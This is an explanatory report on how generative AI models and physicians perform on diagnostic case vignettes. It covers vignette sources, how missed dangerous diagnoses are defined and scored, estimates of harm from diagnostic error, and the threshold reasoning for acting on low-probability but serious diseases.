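# How generative AI compares with physicians on diagnostic case vignettes, and the problem of missed dangerous diagnoses

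## Background: diagnosis, case vignettes and tests of machines against physicians

Medical diagnosis means working out which disease or condition explains a patient's symptoms. Researchers have studied computer programs that assist with diagnosis since the 1950s, and have mostly tested them on case vignettes, which are descriptions of patients written by clinicians. A physician or a program reads each vignette and answers questions about it. Large language models, the generative AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now score higher than physicians on many of these tests. However, most of the scores are averages, which give little weight to the occasional answer that leaves out a dangerous disease. Overlooking a heart attack is a far worse mistake than misnaming a harmless rash, but in a simple count of correct answers, each counts as one wrong answer.

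### One patient, from triage to final diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes diagnosis as a cycle. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, and repeat these steps until they know enough to act. The information comes from the patient's history, a physical examination, tests, and consultation with colleagues.

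Chest pain illustrates the cycle well because it is common and its causes range from trivial to fatal. It accounts for more than 7 million visits to US emergency departments each year, according to *The HEART score has less utility with high sensitivity troponin*. *Does This Patient With Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* (2015) reports that only about 10% of patients with acute chest pain turn out to have an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack.

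One worked case in *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* concerns a 75-year-old man with high blood pressure and high cholesterol. An ambulance brings him to hospital after ninety minutes of crushing chest pain with vomiting. Neither nitroglycerin nor aspirin has relieved the pain. In most emergency departments, a nurse would see him first and decide how urgently he needs care, which is called triage. The nurse has little information at this point. According to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), triage nurses at one Boston hospital record age and sex, the main complaint, a presumptive diagnosis, a short note, an urgency number, how the patient arrived, and vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. For chest pain, *Acute Coronary Syndrome*, a guide for family physicians, also recommends an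 electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within 10 minutes of arrival.

A physician then takes the history and examines the patient. In US teaching hospitals this is often a resident, a physician still in specialist training. A fully qualified physician, called an attending, supervises the resident and adds a statement to the resident's notes. Several studies compare models with residents and attendings separately.

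The physician uses the history and examination to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, usually in order of likelihood. For this man, a heart attack is at the top of the list, which makes it the leading diagnosis. But *Advantage of Using of High-Sensitivity Troponin I Compared to Conventional Troponin I* names several conditions that can look the same: pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Acid reflux can also cause similar pain but is much less dangerous.

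Tests move conditions up and down this list. The probability of a disease before a test result arrives is the pretest probability, and the probability afterwards is the post-test probability. How far a result should shift the estimate depends on two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, combines them as follows:

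post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and that of a negative result is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. A result with a ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers it.

The worked case applies this rule to estimate the probability that the man is having a heart attack from a blocked coronary artery. For chest pain patients aged 75 to 84, the starting probability is 16%, and being male raises it to about 20%, or odds of 0.25. Typical pain that spreads to the back has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, and sweating with vomiting has a ratio of 1.3. Multiplying these gives odds of about 0.62, or a probability of 38%. The first blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is raised.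 A single raised value has a ratio of only 1.4, so the probability rises only to 46%. His ECG is entirely normal, which has a ratio of 0.23 and lowers the probability to 17%.

The case sets its threshold for catheterization at 10%, so the man still qualifies, although a physician might be tempted to stop here. In catheterization, a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the coronary arteries to look directly for the blockage. Two further troponin tests show the level rising from 32 to 48 and then 80 nanograms per litre. This pattern has a likelihood ratio of about 6, which by the same arithmetic raises the probability to roughly 55%. If catheterization shows a blocked artery, that becomes the final diagnosis; otherwise, the physician returns to the rest of the list.

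These percentages are less precise than they look, because multiplying the ratios in sequence assumes that each finding adds independent evidence, and repeated measurements of the same protein are not independent. Troponin also rises for other reasons, such as kidney disease, heart failure and sepsis, which is why *Advances in the Diagnosis and Management of Acute Coronary Syndrome* advises against basing a diagnosis on a single raised value. Most clinicians never do the calculation explicitly, as the National Academies acknowledge. Good diagnosis still requires them to follow its logic by starting with an estimate, revising it in proportion to the evidence, and acting well before they are certain.

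### What a case vignette makes possible

To turn this man's case into a vignette, a clinician would describe it up to a chosen moment, perhaps just after the first ECG, and then ask a question, such as what the three most likely diagnoses are or what the physician should do next. The clinician usually knows how the case ended, or has a panel of experts agree on the best answer, so graders have an answer to mark against.

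The main advantage of vignettes is that hundreds of people can answer the same one, whereas nobody can rerun a real patient's emergency department visit with a different physician. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the journal version of the Boston preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reused five primary care cases for which 553 practitioners had already estimated pretest and post-test probabilities. They put the same questions to OpenAI's o1-preview and collected 100 answers to each case.

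As this example suggests, physicians' answers can be reused. Much of what researchers know about models and physicians comes from comparing a new model's answers with answers that physicians gave years earlier. This costs less and is efficient, but it provides weaker evidence than a test in which everyone answers at the same time and the same graders mark all the answers together. A vignette also tests only part of the work of diagnosis, since its author has already decided which facts to include.

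### Where the cases come from

The best-known cases are the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The physician Richard Cabot introduced them in 1923, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published them ever since. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the format, in which a presenter sets out a patient's history and preliminary test results. An expert physician, given only this information, argues through a differential diagnosis and commits to a final answer. Pathology then provides the definitive diagnosis. Researchers test a model by giving it only the text that comes before the expert's discussion.

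The conferences describe real patients, but the cases are hardly typical. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, point out that they are dense with information, heavily curated, and weighted towards rare diseases and unusual presentations. The curation makes diagnosis easier. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) recast 304 of the conferences so that the reader had to ask for each finding and order each test, and physicians with a median of 12 years' experience reached the right diagnosis in 20% of cases. Models also depend on the full text. When Buckley and colleagues revealed cases to OpenAI's o3 model one event at a time, its list of possible diagnoses contained the correct one in 27% of cases after the first event, and its accuracy rose by 28 percentage points by the fifth.

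Teaching cases are designed to release information gradually. NEJM Healer, an online curriculum from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine, presents virtual patients in four stages: the triage presentation, the patient's answers to questions about other symptoms, the physical examination, and the test results. The reader writes a new assessment at each stage. These cases can therefore show whether a physician or model considered a dangerous disease at triage, before test results revealed it.

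Published cases are a less reliable test of models than of people, because a model may have seen the case and its answer in its training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this in 143 of the journal conferences. o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later. Chance could easily produce a difference this large, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of memorization.

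Unpublished cases avoid the problem of memorization. The same team used six vignettes from a 1994 evaluation of computer diagnostic systems by E. S. Berner and colleagues, which researchers have kept out of public view for this reason. For each vignette, respondents give three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 97% for o1-preview, against 74% for physicians who had only conventional resources such as reference works and internet search. However, six cases are very few, and tests that are kept secret tend to be small. A statistical model that allowed for differences between cases and between physicians estimated the lead at 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 41.

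Records of real patients are the closest of these materials to practice, though strictly speaking they are not vignettes, because nobody has edited them for a reader. Brodeur and colleagues took the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients from a Boston hospital and extracted what the notes contained at three moments: triage, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two attending physicians and two OpenAI models each proposed up to five diagnoses at each moment. Two other attendings graded the lists without knowing their source. Physicians determined the correct diagnosis by reading the whole record, including later visits, so the answer key is a judgment that depends on what the hospital eventually found.

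### From symbolic logic to language models

In July 1959, *Science* published *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), which analyzed physicians' reasoning in terms of symbolic logic, probability and value theory. Brodeur and colleagues credit Ledley and Lusted with proposing difficult cases as the standard for judging diagnostic computing, a standard that has lasted for more than 65 years. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, ranks the article as the most important in its field before 1960. It also notes that computers of the period processed data only in batches, so a program could not question a physician step by step.

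By the 1970s researchers had built expert systems, which *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* describes as programs that reach a decision from a store of knowledge and a set of if-then rules. One of them, CASNET, advised on glaucoma. The best known, MYCIN, dealt with infections. According to *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board*, MYCIN held about 500 rules, and after the physician answered a series of short questions, it listed the bacteria most likely to be responsible in order of probability. Later programs generated a differential diagnosis for a much wider range of diseases, and their developers regularly tested them on cases from the Boston conferences.

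A large language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. Any diagnostic ability it has comes from this training, not from medical rules that someone wrote into it.

The first results were respectable but not outstanding. In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the text of 70 conferences. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 64% of them, and its first choice was correct in 39%. They reported that an earlier evaluation of two older diagnosis generators on the same series of conferences had found success rates of 58% to 68%, although on a cruder measure. On this evidence, GPT-4 roughly matched specialized software, which was notable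 mainly because nobody had designed it for medicine.

### Why the date of a result matters

On the same 70 conferences, GPT-4 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 72.9% of cases, and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, did so in 88.6%. The gap was far wider on a set of five cases about management, meaning the choice of tests and treatment. Brodeur and colleagues report median scores on these cases of 42% for GPT-4 and 89% for o1-preview, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. Judged by GPT-4 alone, language models would have seemed only slightly better than physicians at this task.

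Medical journals publish studies much more slowly than developers release new models. The physicians' scores on the management cases come from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial that ran from November 2023 to April 2024 and appeared in print in 2025, after OpenAI had released o1-preview. The o1-preview results appeared in *Science* on April 30, 2026, more than nineteen months after the model's release. According to the article, newer models such as o3 had already supplanted o1-preview. Buckley and colleagues have since run part of their work on GPT-5.4, and newer models have followed. Most published comparisons with physicians therefore describe models from 2023 to 2025 that their developers have replaced.

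An old result is still informative if readers keep in mind which model produced it and in what year. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to match or exceed the scores they report. The record so far supports them on overall accuracy, but it doesn't justify the same confidence on every measure. In the NEJM Healer cases, o1-preview wrote up its reasoning far better than GPT-4 but did not name significantly more of the cannot-miss diagnoses, which are conditions too dangerous to leave off the list of possible diagnoses even when another is more likely.

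## What counts as a cannot-miss diagnosis

A diagnosis is cannot-miss for a particular patient when overlooking it would cause serious harm, recognizing it promptly would prevent at least part of that harm, and what the clinician knows about the patient makes it plausible enough to consider.

The first two criteria match two of the reasons *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives for choosing the five time-critical diseases in EDBench-CP, a benchmark that uses emergency department records of patients with chest pain. Each disease has high short-term mortality without treatment, and each has a treatment that depends on timing. The third reason is that an emergency department can confirm or exclude each disease with a test, so a miss reflects the workup rather than a gap in the record. This requirement is sensible for a benchmark but does not belong in a general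 definition, because some dangerous conditions have no test.

The plausibility criterion is explicit in TWED, a teaching checklist in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*. Its first question is which life- or limb-threatening conditions there are "in this patient". Without those last three words, a physician would have to list every deadly cause of headache for every patient with a headache, and the list would no longer help to decide who needs urgent tests.

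A diagnosis can count as cannot-miss even if the patient doesn't have the disease. Aortic dissection belonged on the list for the 75-year-old man with crushing chest pain whether or not his aorta was torn. A physician can properly dismiss a dissection for good reason after considering it, but never thinking of it is an error even if the patient turns out to be fine.

### Origins in medical teaching

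The idea is most prominent in emergency medicine. In 1991 Wrenn and Slovis published ten commandments for the specialty, one of which was "Assume the worst". *Revisiting the Ten Commandments of Emergency Medicine* (Evans and Slovis, 2021) kept it. The paper describes the emergency physician's task as ruling out threats to life, limb or vision, and says that avoiding a dangerous miss matters more than reaching the correct diagnosis. It also warns that, as hospital medicine becomes more specialized, emergency physicians should not assume that the ward team will consider a broad range of dangerous diseases.

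Croskerry (2002) called this approach "rule out worst-case scenario" and listed it in a table of decision strategies that also included pattern recognition. Koyfman and Long (2025) call it "the worst first" and contrast it with how medical students usually learn to work, listing the most likely conditions first and returning to the unusual ones later if there is time. Emergency physicians often lack both that time and an established relationship with the patient.

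General practice arrived at a similar rule by a different route. John Murtagh, an Australian general practitioner and textbook author, entered rural practice in 1969 with his wife, also a doctor. As he recounts in *Diagnostic modelling in General Practice* (2011), they were the only practitioners in their community and also managed the local hospital. His diagnostic model consists of five questions. An exam-preparation summary, *Murtagh – PROMPT Model*, gives them as follows:

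1. What are the most probable diagnoses?
2. What serious disorders should not be missed?
3. What do physicians often miss?
4. Does the patient have one of the conditions that commonly masquerade as something else?
5. Is the patient trying to tell the physician something else?

*Diagnostic strategies used in primary care* describes the first two questions as a separate strategy, called "restricted rule outs" or "Murtagh's process". For each common complaint, the physician learns the most common cause and a shortlist of serious diagnoses to rule out. Some diagnosis textbooks similarly mark certain alternatives to the leading diagnosis as "must not miss".

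Teachers of the method also acknowledge its drawbacks. The Society for Academic Emergency Medicine's student primer, *Developing a Case-Specific Differential Diagnosis* (2008), warns that ruling out the worst case can lead to extensive workups and delay the diagnosis of less common, non-critical diseases. An unnamed commenter, writing in the margin of a copy of the commandments article on the Broome Docs website, does not object to considering the worst but argues that assuming it leads to massive over-testing, false positives and overdiagnosis. GPnotebook's *'Rule-out' syndrome* recommends that general practitioners consider up to five likely diagnoses and only two that are unlikely but serious or treatable.

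Much of this criticism is answered by the definition above, which requires a physician to consider a disease, not to assume the patient has it. Considering it may take only a question or a brief examination, and doesn't require a scan. This is also the step where physicians tend to fail. According to *Diagnostic error*, lack of knowledge accounts for fewer than 5% of diagnostic errors among practising clinicians, who usually know about the disease but don't think of it when they should.

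### What a cannot-miss diagnosis is not

Several neighbouring ideas overlap with the cannot-miss diagnosis, and studies that score one of them do not necessarily measure the others.

A cannot-miss diagnosis may not be the most likely one. SAEM gives the example of a 71-year-old man with pain in his right flank. He probably has a kidney stone, but the most important condition to consider is an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. A physician who names only the kidney stone will be right about most such patients but will miss a life-threatening aneurysm in a few.

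The correct final diagnosis is different again, and sometimes it doesn't name a specific cause. In EDBench-CP, the most frequent primary diagnosis at discharge was "chest pain", in 673 of the 9,073 cases with a readable diagnosis. The researchers regard this as a legitimate diagnosis, which records that the hospital excluded the dangerous causes without finding a specific one. In *Identifying safe care processes when GPs work in or alongside emergency departments*, general practitioners who work in emergency departments also put excluding serious disease ahead of making a diagnosis, which may not be possible within the limits of the service.

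Some cannot-miss diagnoses, such as heart attacks, are common, while many rare diseases are harmless or progress so slowly that a delay of months changes little. In the records that Wu, Yang and colleagues used, aortic dissection was the principal diagnosis for 26 patients and costochondritis, a painful inflammation where the ribs meet the breastbone, for 40. Both were uncommon in these records, but only the dissection is dangerous to overlook. Costochondritis may be more common than this count suggests, because the records cover only admitted patients and most people with it presumably go home.

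A red flag is a finding, such as unexplained weight loss, whereas a cannot-miss diagnosis is a possible explanation for it, such as cancer. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* compared seven clinical guidelines with seven reviews of guidelines, and all of their definitions described red flags as signs or symptoms. The two terms are easy to confuse. For example, the summary of Murtagh's model labels his question about serious disorders "red flags" but then lists the flags and the disorders separately. Some dangerous diseases cause no red flags at first, so a physician who waits for one will miss them.

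Finally, a triage level depends on more than the eventual disease. About 79% of the patients in EDBench-CP were in the two most urgent triage categories, but only 16% had one of the time-critical diseases as their principal diagnosis. The others may still have been triaged correctly, since they needed urgent attention partly because nobody yet knew which patients were having a heart attack.

### Four hard examples

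Suppose a healthy 24-year-old has had chest pain since moving furniture, and pressing on one rib reproduces it. An aortic dissection would meet the first two criteria, since it can kill within hours and emergency surgery can save the patient. But it may not meet the plausibility criterion, because dissection is very rare at this age without an inherited weakness of the artery wall, and the tenderness suggests a strained muscle or sore cartilage. A physician could reasonably leave dissection off the list.

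Dissection belongs on the list if the pain began suddenly between the shoulder blades, or if the patient's father died of a torn aorta. The tenderness doesn't rule it out, because someone with a sore rib can also have a torn aorta. Older age is another reason to consider the aorta. Evans and Slovis recommend evaluating it aggressively in every older patient with back, flank or abdominal pain. Deciding which diagnoses cannot be missed therefore requires the details of the case as well as a list of dangerous diseases.

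The bar for considering a disease can also be much lower than the bar for testing for it. Asking about family history and checking the pulse in both arms take a minute, while a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries, costs $281 at the prices in EDBench-CP and exposes the patient to radiation.

Cancer meets the second criterion, that prompt recognition benefits the patient, even when it is incurable. An earlier diagnosis can still bring pain relief, prevent complications such as pressure on the spinal cord, and give the patient time to make plans. A physician drawing up a differential also cannot know whether a cancer is curable before establishing that there is one. Murtagh's list includes cancer. A benchmark restricted to diseases that kill within hours or days would leave it out, which is defensible in an emergency department but much less so in a family practice.

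Murtagh's list includes "imminent or potential suicide" as a separate entry, next to asthma and infections, although suicidal intent is not a disease and no blood test or scan can detect it. The harm is as serious as any, and a physician who recognizes the danger can respond to it. Plausibility is harder to judge than for a heart attack, because risk factors are a poor guide to who will die by suicide. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Helping patients stay safe from suicide* therefore advises doctors to be alert to the possibility in all groups of patients and to ask about it directly. The definition should cover dangerous states as well as diseases, because an answer key that lists only diseases would leave out the suicidal thoughts of a patient who came about insomnia.

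In the last example, the answer is true but incomplete. Haemolytic uremic syndrome is a complication of some gut infections, especially those that cause bloody diarrhoea. It destroys red blood cells and can shut down the kidneys. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2023), emergency physicians graded the main diagnoses that GPT-4 and three physicians gave for 45 vignettes. Under their rules, acute gastroenteritis was a wrong answer for a patient with haemolytic uremic syndrome, even though the patient did have gastroenteritis, because missing the complication can be fatal.

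The same graders in effect judged how close an answer was by its consequences for the patient, so they were lenient when those consequences were small. For example, they accepted "pneumonia" for a flare-up of chronic lung disease because pneumonia is a major cause of such flare-ups and the substitution might make little difference to treatment.

Haemolytic uraemic syndrome does not need to be on the list for every patient with gastroenteritis. Another of the 45 vignettes describes a 14-year-old boy with vomiting and diarrhoea after a picnic with undercooked chicken. He has no blood in his stools and can drink normally. The correct answer is salmonella infection, with no need for emergency care. The syndrome is much less plausible in this boy than in a pale child who has had bloody diarrhoea and has stopped passing urine.

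### Three ways of fixing the target

Before researchers can score an answer for missed dangerous diagnoses, they must decide which diagnoses it should have included. They have done this in at least three ways.

One is to write a list for each case. *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024) did so for 20 NEJM Healer teaching cases, and three attending internists verified the lists. Brodeur and colleagues reused these lists to score o1-preview's answers at the triage stage, on the grounds that accuracy alone does not capture how much diagnoses differ in severity. The measure is the inclusion rate:

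inclusion rate = listed cannot-miss diagnoses that the answer names / all cannot-miss diagnoses on the case's list

Brodeur and colleagues left out two of the 20 cases because they had no cannot-miss diagnoses. Such cases are to be expected if plausibility is part of the definition, since some patients are not in any realistic danger. The approach fits the definition closely, but it depends heavily on whoever writes the lists. It also treats every listed disease as equally important and does not penalize an answer for naming twenty other diseases as well.

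A second approach is to fix one set of diseases for all cases. Wu, Yang and colleagues chose heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, pneumothorax and cardiac tamponade, in which fluid around the heart prevents it from filling. They count only patients whose principal diagnosis was one of these five. A language model compares each final answer with the hospital's diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 is a dangerous miss:

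dangerous-miss rate = patients with a listed disease whose answer scores 1 or 2 / all patients with a listed disease

An answer that gives the right disease only as a secondary diagnosis can score 3, which is not a dangerous miss. A fixed set of diagnoses is easy to apply to thousands of records and leaves less room for argument about individual patients, but its boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Wu, Yang and colleagues excluded unstable angina, a warning stage before a heart attack, because its immediate risk is lower and doctors diagnose it from the patient's history instead of a confirmatory test. They excluded a perforated oesophagus because it was the principal diagnosis in only four cases, yet they kept cardiac tamponade, which was the principal diagnosis in none. Common diseases also dominate the result. Of the 139 patients who count towards the rate in their main evaluation, 88 had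 heart attacks and only 7 had aortic dissections.

The third approach asks experts how much harm would follow from leaving out an action, rather than from missing a diagnosis. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, such as ordering a test or sending the patient to an emergency department. Their nine-point scale combined whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its harms with how severe the harm would be if a clinician made the wrong choice. An omission counts as severely harmful only if all three raters call it severe; otherwise, the researchers downgrade it to moderate. This approach comes closest to measuring what happens to the patient, because a diagnosis helps only if it leads to action. However, an answer can score well without showing that the physician or model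 considered the right disease.

### One invented answer under all three

The same answer can pass or fail depending on which diagnoses it is checked for. In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with sudden chest pain that spreads to her back. She had a knee replacement two weeks ago and has not yet had an ECG. A model answers that pulmonary embolism is most likely, that pneumonia and pleurisy (an inflamed lining of the lung) are possible, and that she needs an immediate CT scan of the arteries in her lungs. It does not mention a heart attack, an aortic dissection, an ECG or a troponin test.

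Suppose three physicians, working only from this description, agree on three cannot-miss diagnoses: pulmonary embolism, heart attack and aortic dissection. The answer includes one of the three, so its inclusion rate is 33%.

When cannot-miss diagnoses are a fixed set of diseases, the score depends on what the hospital eventually finds. An answer of pulmonary embolism is correct if the patient has one, but it is a dangerous miss if she has an aortic dissection. If she only has a strained muscle, her case does not count towards the rate of dangerous misses.

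If two of three experts rate the potential harm from the omitted ECG as severe and the third rates it as moderate, the omission counts as moderately harmful rather than severe because the experts are not unanimous. The third expert changes the result without disputing that the patient needed an ECG.

| Target | Hospital finds pulmonary embolism | Hospital finds aortic dissection | Hospital finds a strained muscle |
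|---|---|---|---|
| List for this case | 1 of 3 named | 1 of 3 named | 1 of 3 named |
| Fixed set of diseases | No dangerous miss | Dangerous miss | Not counted |
| Harm ratings for the omitted ECG | Moderate harm | Moderate harm | Moderate harm |

The first and third rows stay the same because they score the answer against what anyone could have known when the patient arrived, while the middle row scores it against the outcome. For a single patient, the middle row therefore depends partly on luck. The model neglected dissection in every column, but this counts against it in only one. Over many patients the luck evens out, and the dangerous-miss rate then estimates how often patients with these diseases would go undiagnosed, which the other two measures do not.

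A longer answer could also raise the inclusion rate without being any safer. If the model had added "heart attack and aortic dissection are also possible" but still ordered only the lung scan, its inclusion rate would rise to 100%, but its harm rating would not change because nobody would have recorded an ECG.

### How far physicians agree

Two of the three targets depend directly on physicians' judgment about danger, so it matters whether other physicians would have set them differently. The evidence on this is mostly indirect.

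The most encouraging figure comes from the NOHARM ratings, where the three raters' scores fell within a three-point band on the nine-point scale for 95.5% of the actions that the panel judged appropriate or inappropriate. That is strong agreement, but the task was easier than writing a list, because the raters only had to judge actions that language models had proposed and a physician had condensed. The figure also excludes actions that the panel considered uncertain, where disagreement was probably greatest. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues add that the ratings reflect how academic medical centres practise.

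Physicians agree less when they have to produce the diagnosis themselves. In *Taking a closer look*, a trial of a diagnostic app in urgent care, two expert physicians assessed 986 cases and shared at least one diagnosis in 68.0% of them. The figure rose to 75.8% after a third physician also counted pairs of diagnoses as matches if they differed mainly in wording, such as two codes for an injury. The trial measured agreement on diagnoses in general, and agreement on dangerous ones might be higher or lower.

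Physicians also vary in how thoroughly they ask about red flags. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* gave four primary care physicians 37 vignettes with 77 relevant red flags in total. The most thorough physician asked about 77.9% of the flags and the least thorough about 58.4%. Red flags are warning signs rather than diagnoses, but a physician who does not ask about one has less reason to consider the disease it may indicate.

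One remedy is to reach agreement through a formal procedure. *Lists of potential diagnoses that final-year medical students need to consider* used a modified Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds, to revise lists for 37 common signs, symptoms and disease processes. The lists initially contained 277 items. This kind of procedure can produce a stable list for a complaint such as chest pain, but it does not show whether physicians would agree on which items apply to a given patient, and the plausibility criterion depends on that judgment. Researchers could test this agreement fairly simply by having several physicians independently write cannot-miss lists for the same vignettes and counting how often the same diseases appeared. Verification by three internists, as in the 20 teaching cases, is a weaker check, because physicians who review a finished list may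 approve diseases they would not have thought to include.

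## Why a missed dangerous diagnosis weighs more than a false alarm

The case for scoring missed dangerous diagnoses separately from overall accuracy rests on three premises:

1. A limited set of diseases accounts for much of the serious harm from diagnostic error.
2. Missing one of these diseases usually costs a patient far more than checking for it needlessly.
3. Average accuracy counts a miss and a needless check as one error each.

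If all of these claims are true, a model can become more accurate while its mistakes do more harm, so a test of diagnostic safety needs to measure missed diagnoses separately from accuracy. The point about accuracy is arithmetic, but the claims about harm are empirical, and researchers disagree about some of the figures behind them.

### Where the harm falls

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000) die or become permanently disabled each year because clinicians miss a dangerous disease or diagnose it late. About 371,000 of them die. For each of 15 diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases a year by the share that clinicians miss or diagnose late, and then by the estimated share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability.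 They extrapolated from these results to all other dangerous diseases.

The 15 diseases are five vascular events, five infections and five cancers, and they account for about half of the total. Five of the diseases make up 39% of the total: stroke, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer.

| Disease | New US cases a year | Missed or delayed | Serious harms a year |
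|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% | 79,000 |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% | 68,000 |
| Blood clots in the veins, including pulmonary embolism | 320,000 | 20.4% | 35,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% | 32,000 |
| Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 96,000 | 35.6% | 21,000 |
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 |

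Heart attacks are 13 times as common as aortic aneurysms and dissections but lead to only about half as many serious harms from misdiagnosis, because clinicians rarely miss a heart attack. In benchmarks such as EDBench-CP, most of the cases that count towards the dangerous-miss rate are heart attacks, so a model could do well on those cases and still miss the diseases that physicians most often overlook.

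The division of harm among diseases is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers had one average figure for how often a diagnostic error causes serious harm, and they adjusted it for each disease with severity weights from malpractice claims. They report that the weights do not affect the total, only each disease's share of it. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a small hospital study that reviewed patients' care instead of claims, gives the division some support. It found 61 diagnostic errors among 347 patients, and more than half of them involved infections or cardiovascular disease. However, most of these errors did not cause major harm, so the study is better evidence of where errors occur in general than of where the most harmful ones occur.

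### The dispute over the totals

In an editorial in the same journal, *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) accepted that the problem is large but questioned the headline number. They traced the average harm figure to five studies, which recorded 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors, or 30.8%. Two of the studies asked physicians to recall an error, and physicians probably remember the ones that ended badly. Two others used records selected for signs of trouble, which also tends to inflate the rate. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports and probably understated the rate.

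The editorial also argues against counting secondary diagnoses, since a missed disease that kills or disables a patient would normally appear as the main one. Newman-Toker and colleagues' own analysis without secondary diagnoses gave 549,000 serious harms. The editorial describes this figure as closer to the truth, and describes errors as contributing to the harm rather than causing it.

An earlier report with the same lead author met much stronger opposition. In December 2022, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published a review of diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and headlines reported more than 7 million misdiagnoses a year. According to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), the review's estimate that errors kill 0.2% of patients came from one small study with a single death. The statistical uncertainty ranged from 0.005% to 1.1%,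 or 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The review called this range implausibly wide and used a narrower one instead. MDedge's *Emergency physicians take issue with AHRQ errors report* adds that the overall error and harm rates came from three studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland.

ACEP Now belongs to the American College of Emergency Physicians, which had signed a letter of protest with nine other organizations, so it was not a neutral observer. But some of the criticism came from researchers who study diagnostic error. Hardeep Singh, who has worked on the subject since 2005, accused the draft of cherry-picking, although he considers diagnostic error a significant problem. Mark Graber, a peer reviewer of the report and later a co-author of the editorial, thought the report was honest about how little evidence there was. Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic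 Error Rates* quotes a statement from the report's team, who replied that their figure attributes 6.7% of emergency-related deaths to diagnostic error, which is within the 5.2% to 13% that autopsy studies find.

The national estimate of 795,000 does not depend on the disputed death rate, but it takes its error rates for five diseases from the same review. One of the cross-checks on the total also draws on that review, so it is less independent than it appears. Estimates for other countries can be far lower. InSight+ (2025), a publication of the Medical Journal of Australia, reports 21,000 serious harms and 4,000 deaths a year in Australia. Per capita, these are roughly a third and an eighth of the US estimates.

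Most of this uncertainty is about the total harm, but the case for measuring omissions depends on how that harm is distributed. A more relevant gap is that Newman-Toker and colleagues counted harm only from missed and delayed diagnoses, and not from unnecessary tests, false positives or the treatment of conditions that would never have troubled the patient. Their figures therefore cannot show that a miss is worse than a false alarm, which would require comparing the harm from both.

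### When a small probability justifies action

Suppose a patient has a dangerous disease with probability p, and a physician must decide whether to act. Let B be the net benefit of acting on a patient who has the disease, and C the net harm of acting on a patient who does not. Over many such patients, acting gains an average of pB from those who are ill and loses an average of (1 − p)C on those who are not. It is worthwhile when

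pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

Pauker and Kassirer developed this decision threshold for tests as well as treatments in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If B is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If B is ten times C, it is about 9%. If the two are equal, it is 50%. A physician who cared only about being right as often as possible would treat them as equal and ignore every disease with a probability below 50%. That physician would have sent home the 75-year-old man with crushing chest pain, who had a 17% probability of a heart attack after his normal ECG.

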